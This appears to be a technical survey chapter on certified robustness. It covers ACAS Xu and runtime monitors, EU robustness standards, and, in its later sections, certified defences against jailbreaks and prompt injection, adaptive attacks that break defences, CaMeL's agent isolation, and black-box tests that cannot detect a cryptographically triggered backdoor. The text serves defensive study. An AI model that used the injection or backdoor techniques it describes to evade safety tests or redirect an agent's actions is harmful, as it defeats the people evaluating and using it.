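An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. It turns some assumptions into limits that an operator can enforce. For ACAS Xu with rounding, one such limit would be a speed of at least 1,000 feet per second, the lowest speed Bak and Tran's proof covers.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal system and its vertical counterpart. They ran the networks on every point of a grid covering the operational design domain and compared the results with the original table. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the correct advisory in a table of exceptions. In use, the program first checks this table and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

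| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and exceptions | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined program agrees with the original table at every grid point, even if the networks are poor, because worse networks only make the table of exceptions larger. The program makes each decision in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the system needs only one decision a second.

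The guarantee doesn't cover states between grid points, which the program rounds to the nearest grid point. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which misplaces the intruder by about 4,400 feet at the maximum distance of 56,000 feet. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design that avoids this gap. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, starting with DeepPoly, to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Any box without a proof went into the table of exceptions, so an incomplete verifier increases memory use but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

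Agreement with the original table also doesn't ensure that aircraft avoid collisions, since the table itself could be wrong. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, although the standards for ACAS Xu cover speeds up to 600 knots. Speed isn't an input to this version, so if a faster intruder appears, the program issues an advisory as usual, with no sign that the guarantee no longer applies.

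### When a monitor is wrong

Operating limits therefore need a monitor that checks during use whether the system is within them. Suppose a monitor allows ACAS Xu with rounding to run only when the measured speed is at least 1,000 feet per second. If the speed sensor reads 4% too high, an aircraft flying at 964.1 feet per second appears to be flying at 1,003, and the monitor accepts it. Bak and Tran found a collision at 964.1 feet per second when the system used the original networks, and the proof for the system with rounding doesn't cover that speed.

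Raising the threshold to 1,040 feet per second would allow for an error of 4%, but it would also reject aircraft that really fly at 1,000 to 1,040. The standards set a maximum of 600 knots, about 1,013 feet per second, so no aircraft within them could pass the check and the system would be useless. Even without the margin, the proof covers only the top 8 knots of the permitted range.

If the monitor misses a departure, the system keeps running without its guarantee. A false alarm shuts off a working system, and if this happens often, people may start to ignore the monitor. At one check per second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 3.6 false alarms an hour. After any alarm, something else has to take over, such as a simpler controller or a pilot. The alarm must also come early enough. In the car example, detecting a brake problem 40 metres from the obstacle is too late.

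It is easy to check whether a speed is within a limit, but harder to check whether an image is like those in the test set. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that image classifiers often give high confidence to inputs unlike their training data, so low confidence is not a reliable way to identify such inputs. Some methods guarantee low confidence on them, but only under strong assumptions about the data. Researchers had also done little work by then on recognizing unfamiliar inputs in object detection, which self-driving cars rely on.

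Some monitors have a proven error rate because their designers set the alarm threshold on a sample of past data. Li and colleagues point out that the proof assumes data in use follow the same distribution as the sample. If the data shift, the proven error rate no longer holds, which is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to detect such shifts. The bounds on distribution shift described earlier don't solve this problem, because they require a limit on the size of the shift.

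### Robustness in European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article sets no perturbation radius, test or minimum score. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act applies to many kinds of AI and leaves technical details to harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but the law presumes that a system that follows them meets the corresponding requirements.

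The standards are late. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, names this delay as one reason for changing the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 15:

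- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. That standard covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The other harmonised standards were still in development.

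Plans for a robustness standard have changed during drafting. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, describes a Part 2 on "accuracy and robustness" that was to contain general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency, and in August 2026 DIN began a separate Part 4 titled "Accuracy".

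ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the international standard most closely related to certificates. Genorma's entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, summarises it as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove the robustness of neural networks. It can help a provider organise a proof, but the provider still has to justify the choice of perturbation set. The entry lists the European version as still in development, so following it doesn't give a provider the legal presumption. Part 1 of the series is an overview of methods, and a planned Part 3 will cover attacks and distribution shift.

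Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft systems, because the Act leaves civil aviation largely to aviation law. The 2026 amendment does the same for machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add the Act's high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, where they should apply by 2 August 2028.

Aviation guidance links robustness more closely to use. Christensen and colleagues describe the 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), known as Issue 02. Developers first define the system's operational design domain and how the system will operate. They must then provide evidence that the model is stable and robust throughout this domain, including in rare situations, and give a measurable bound on how well it generalises. Testing alone isn't enough, because no finite test set covers a large input space. Christensen and colleagues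 argue that their exhaustive comparison meets these objectives for the grid.

EASA has since proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which extends the scope from machine learning to AI in general and was still open for consultation in 2026. An industry standard for assuring machine learning in aircraft, AS6983, is also being developed. So far, developers have shown that networks can fit existing aviation processes only for selected uses of low or medium criticality, such as recognising runway signs.

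### Separate standards or common tests

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards can't define robustness precisely enough. A provider has to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Both choices depend on how the system is used, the data and the type of model. For a video filter that protects children, approving a harmful video is worse than blocking a harmless one. The operator of a system that detects shoplifters may prefer extra false alarms to missed thefts.

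They support this argument with two studies of networks that classify medical images. In one, the network detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and researchers tested it with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the other, the network detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on images from the United States. The tasks are similar and both teams used the same measure of performance, but neither test could replace the other, because resistance to attacks doesn't show that a network works in another country's hospitals, or vice versa.

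Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose several layers of guidance. General standards would set shared terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the changes that matter there. A public collection of methods and benchmarks, which providers could add to, would keep it up to date between revisions.

One argument for common requirements is that a few general standards are easier to write and maintain than one for every field. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, prefers a small number of general requirements, with additions for particular sectors only when strictly necessary, but also expects the general requirements to be clear enough to guide specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible to meet both aims. They point out that the Commission, in its own request, allows standards for particular fields and asks for at least a range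 of technical options.

Shared tests also make it harder for providers to choose easy ones. A provider who alone decides the perturbation set, attack and time limit can usually find a combination that the system passes. AutoAttack exposed this problem in many published defences.

ACAS Xu supports both arguments. Because its ten properties have stayed the same since 2017, anyone can see that proofs that once took hours or days now take less than two minutes. But a verifier can get the top score on this benchmark without checking whether the aircraft collide. Bak and Tran found the collisions only after adding the aircraft's motion and the full range of speeds, which are specific to this use. A common standard could specify how developers report such an analysis, including the arithmetic, the time limits and every assumption about sensors. The speeds, sensor errors and definition of a collision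 would still have to come from aviation.

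## Language models and agents

Most of the networks discussed so far take a fixed-size input and choose from a short list of outputs. A language model reads text of almost any length and writes text in reply. An agent also acts on that text, for instance by sending an email or editing a file. Two kinds of attack matter most here. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get an answer that the developer wanted the model to withhold. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page.

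### Why image certificates transfer poorly

Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token can't change by a small fraction. The usual measure of distance is therefore a count. The $\ell_0$ distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions where their tokens differ. Even a distance of 1 can reverse the meaning of a request, so no radius contains only harmless changes.

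Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes within a radius. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone trying to get past a model's safeguards doesn't need to hide the changes from people. The added text can even be longer than the original request. Added text can also change what the right response is. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a harmful request followed by "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous", which makes the whole message harmless.

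Certificates based on sensitivity don't help much, because standard attention has no useful Lipschitz constant. Stability is also harder to define for a chatbot than for an image classifier, which is stable if its predicted class stays the same. A chatbot can phrase the same refusal in countless ways, and changing one word of an answer can greatly change how much harm it does. Most text certificates therefore protect a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refuse a request. Someone still has to decide which requests to refuse, and the right decision may depend on what the user will do with the answer.

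### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues built the first certified defence against adversarial prompts around a safety filter, a program that labels a text as harmful or safe. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on shortened versions of each prompt. If the attacker can add text only at the end, it works as follows:

1. Choose the largest number of added tokens to defend against, $d$.
2. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
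3. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
4. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version.

Suppose an attacker adds a text $a$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$. If the filter recognises $P$ as harmful, erase-and-check must flag the attacked prompt, whatever the added tokens are. Let $h$ be 1 when the filter flags a text and $E$ be 1 when erase-and-check does. For harmful requests drawn from any distribution $\mathcal{H}$,

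$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}\left[E(P + a)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}\left[h(P)\right] \quad \text{whenever } |a| \le d.$$

The filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests is therefore the certified accuracy of the whole system, and measuring it doesn't require running an attack. Using the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A small classifier, DistilBERT, recognised all 120 held-out requests, which gives 95% confidence that it recognises at least 97.5% of similar ones. Without the erasing step, 12 adversarial tokens reduced this classifier's detection rate to zero.

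The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 40-token prompt and $d = 20$, the number of versions to check is:

| Where the attacker can add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Separately, anywhere | About 619 billion |

In tests with DistilBERT, checking a prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds. Checking for tokens in separate places took 4.59 seconds for four tokens and 28.11 seconds for six.

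Every extra version is also another chance for a false alarm. With $d = 20$ and additions only at the end of the prompt, the system correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The certificate doesn't cover safe prompts, because users gain little from making their own harmless requests look harmful.

The guarantee's value depends on the filter's accuracy. A filter that labelled every text harmful would have 100% certified accuracy, so that figure means little without the false alarm rate. The theorem also covers only additions to a request. Rewriting the request produces a new $P$, and the certificate applies to it only if the filter labels the new wording harmful. Most AdvBench requests are openly harmful, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on carefully disguised requests.

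### Later certificates for text

Randomized smoothing can also work on text by hiding or replacing tokens at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose a detector checks many copies of a prompt, in which each token is hidden independently with probability $\beta$. If an attacker replaces $d$ tokens, the attack has no effect on a copy that hides all of them, which happens with probability $\beta^d$. Even if the detector flagged every copy of the original prompt, those results alone guarantee only that it will flag at least a share $\beta^d$ of the attacked copies. To keep that share above one half for $d = 6$, $\beta$ must be at least 0.891, so each copy shows only about one token in nine.

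For several kinds of random change, Chen and colleagues calculate the best bound that the votes allow. With random token replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on AdvBench. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a set region added to the prompt.

They also attacked existing defences. Most deterministic defences kept almost no robustness, while the randomised ones still resisted in 62% to 88% of cases. Chen and colleagues consider these higher figures misleading. Randomness can make an adversarial text harder to find without eliminating it, as happened with many image defences.

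Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens only in the part of the prompt that an attacker can change, and train the model to work with those tokens missing. On Llama-3, this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter individual characters. The certificate covers a limited number of changed tokens, whereas the 1.2% was measured on particular attacks and could rise with better ones.

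Some defences described as guaranteed assume the part that is hardest to prove. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, and replaces it with a probability that the attack fails, based on known attacks. That probability may be different for a new attack.

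Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that turns each altered copy back into normal text. They prove that a vote over $N$ copies ends in refusal with probability at least $1 - \eta$ if the model refuses each copy with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2N}}.$$

For 100 copies and $\eta = 0.01$, the required refusal rate is about 65%. The theorem is correct about majority votes, but its guarantee applies only if the attacked prompt reaches that rate, and nothing prevents an attacker from finding one that doesn't. In image smoothing, by contrast, the proof limits how far an attacker can shift the vote.

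Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid the radius altogether. Their guarantee suits systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that answers health questions. It combines a capable model $L$ with a small guide model $G$, which the operator trains only on text about the intended subject:

1. $L$ reads the prompt $x$ and writes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens.
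2. The program compares $L(y \mid x)$, the probability that $L$ gives to this answer, with $G(y)$. The guide never reads the prompt.
3. If the ratio is at most $2^{kN}$, the program returns the answer. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times, and then abstains.

An answer can pass only if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$, so each attempt produces it with at most that probability. With up to $T$ attempts, the complete system $M$ satisfies

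$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

If $k = 2$, $T = 1$ and the guide assigns a probability of 0.01 to each token of a 20-token off-topic answer, then no prompt can produce that answer with probability above about $10^{-28}$.

The bound applies to one exact answer at a time. If a system handles 10 requests a second and each forbidden answer has a bound of $10^{-9}$, a particular forbidden answer should appear at most once every three years on average. But if there are 1,000 such answers, some forbidden answer could appear every 28 hours on average. Emde and colleagues can't add up the bounds over all forbidden answers because there are too many, so they check a finite sample. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful answers on the intended subject, such as a wrong dose from the health chatbot.

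### How published defences fared

No existing certificate protects a general-purpose chatbot against all jailbreaks, so developers mostly use defences without proofs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers introducing them had reported success rates near zero. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of benchmark attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

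The researchers gave the attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much effort it would take to break. The success rates therefore don't predict how often a casual attacker would succeed, and they can't be used to rank the defences because they come from different benchmarks. They do show that a low success rate for old attacks is poor evidence of security, as researchers had already learned with image classifiers.

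### Limiting what an agent can do

Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, explains that trusted instructions and untrusted text enter a language model as a single stream of tokens. No known method reliably makes the model follow only the trusted instructions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, therefore limits what untrusted text can make the agent do instead of relying on the model to resist prompt injection.

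*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its main parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the March invoice to the accountant, whose address is in a shared file:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, get the address from the file, send the email.
2. A quarantined model reads the file and extracts the address. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
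4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies it.

An instruction planted in the shared file can't add a step, because the privileged model never reads the file. But it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so CaMeL also needs the tags and the policy. One policy might allow invoices to go only to addresses that the user typed or that appear in the company directory. If the accountant's real address appeared only in the shared file, this policy would block it along with the attacker's, while a looser policy would allow both.

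If the interpreter and the tags are correct, untrusted data can't add tool calls to the plan, and every call that runs satisfies the policy. This holds for any wording and any amount of planted text, even if the text would fool the model. The guarantee doesn't cover a harmful request from the user, a false claim that ends up in a summary, or a policy that permits the wrong action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, and some of its features prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

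This kind of security prevents agents from completing some tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. But other agents with strict rules on information flow have lost up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo. Some tasks, such as "do whatever this email asks", are impossible to plan in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes, acknowledges that its designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

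Other risks depend on which tools the agent encounters. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) draws collections of tools from a realistic distribution and bounds the probability that an agent chooses a suitable tool. When the collections included useless tools with labels such as "[official]", this probability was at most 0.20, with high confidence. The bound applies only to agents that encounter similar tools.

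### Is safety a property of the model?

CaMeL protects users with software outside the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024) that defences against misuse must also mainly be outside the model. In their central example, phishing, the email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and only the linked web page is malicious. The model never receives that page, so it can avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses can do better because they operate where the attack takes place.

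This argument would hold even if the model followed its rules perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment. O'Keefe considers blanket statements in either direction unhelpful.

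Erase-and-check supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. It gives identical requests from a marketer and a criminal the same label, so if only the criminal's use is harmful, the label is wrong for one of them. A certificate would guarantee that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. Similarly, proofs about the collision avoidance networks' advisories didn't establish that the aircraft would avoid each other.

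Measures inside the model can still be useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise. In a footnote, they accept that many developers reasonably make their models refuse all nude images, even though the model can't know whether the person shown has consented. Refusing all emails would be much harder to justify because it would block far more legitimate use. This difference gives a practical test for O'Keefe's more general position. A restriction inside the model makes sense where it can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, or where refusing the whole category blocks little legitimate use.

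Some risks also arise in many settings. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where people use it, with work on general risks such as a model's ability to evade human control. Studying the model can provide evidence about that ability, but how much harm the model could do still depends on its tools and permissions.

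### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published in May 2026. It adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

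The theorem concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks. If prompts can have any length, $\Gamma$ is infinite, because anyone can add harmless words to a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, so for any number $n$, the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits" is true for infinitely many prompts $x$ in $\Gamma$.

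Suppose that, however large $n$ is, the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some $x$. A program could search through all the prompts in $\Gamma$ and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt with a valid proof. Apart from some fixed code, the program needs to store only the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so for large $n$ the program is shorter than $n$ bits. But it outputs the prompt, so the statement proved about that prompt is false. This contradiction means the checker can't verify any such proof when $n$ is large enough.

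The theorem therefore shows that some true statements about blocked prompts have no proof that the checker can verify. These statements are about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or will get past a filter. The theorem doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts evade any policy. For example, a filter that allows only ten fixed questions blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet no other prompt gets through.

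A second theorem covers models with a limit on prompt length. In one case of its proof, each blocked prompt has a short program that outputs it. The statement about program length is then false for all of these prompts, so the lack of a proof doesn't indicate an unprovable truth. The length limit also makes the number of prompts finite, so a table listing the right decision for each one would be a perfect filter. Such a table is logically possible but too large to build in practice.

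NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice has better support than the general claim, and the results from Nasr and colleagues are direct evidence for it. Vassilev also gives a simpler reason why filters fail: language is ambiguous. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and a filter that receives only the words has to treat all three alike.

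### What black-box tests can miss

In a black-box test, the tester can send inputs and read outputs but can't inspect the model's weights. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong such a test can be when a model behaves differently in deployment. Suppose a model is unsafe only on certain trigger inputs and gives the same outputs as a safe model on all others. A test input is a trigger with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and an input in deployment is a trigger with probability at least $\delta$. Triggers change the average loss, a measure of harm between 0 and 1, by $L$.

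With $m$ independent test inputs, the chance of meeting no trigger is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and the two models then look identical. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the risk in deployment has an expected error of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for at least one of the two models. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, $\delta$ is 0.5 and $L$ is 1, the expected error after 1,000 tests is at least 11 percentage points. About 30,000 tests would find such a trigger with 95% probability. The result complements the bound on distribution shift described earlier. The difference between $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ can't exceed the total variation distance between test and deployed data, so a low limit on that distance also limits the hidden risk.

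For testers who choose each input after seeing earlier outputs, the bound is much weaker:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

In the same example, this is only about 0.002 percentage points. The proof places triggers at random among all inputs, so on average they are as rare in deployment as in testing. It therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester can miss a large risk.

Srivastava uses cryptography to get that stronger result. Each input contains a code, and the model misbehaves only if the code matches the rest of the input. Someone with a secret key can create matching codes easily, but a tester without the key can't. Every input in deployment can therefore trigger the misbehavior, while no tester with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing. The result depends on trapdoor one-way functions, whose existence is widely assumed by cryptographers but unproven.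 It also requires that the tester can't compute the function that checks the codes, and that someone adds matching codes to the inputs in deployment. It therefore describes a deliberate backdoor better than a car that fails in snow because its developers rarely tested it there.

All three results describe worst cases, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary training produces such models. The paper also proposes using a probe to detect triggers in a model's internal activity. With a fairly accurate probe, estimating the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 inputs from testing and another 62,000 from deployment. The formula for this sample size doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in testing, which seems too optimistic, because test inputs without triggers can't show how much harm triggers cause.

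The method also assumes access to deployed inputs, which the black-box tester doesn't have. An operator with that access doesn't need a probe, because grading the outputs for 738 random deployed inputs, as described earlier for certified accuracy, gives the same precision.
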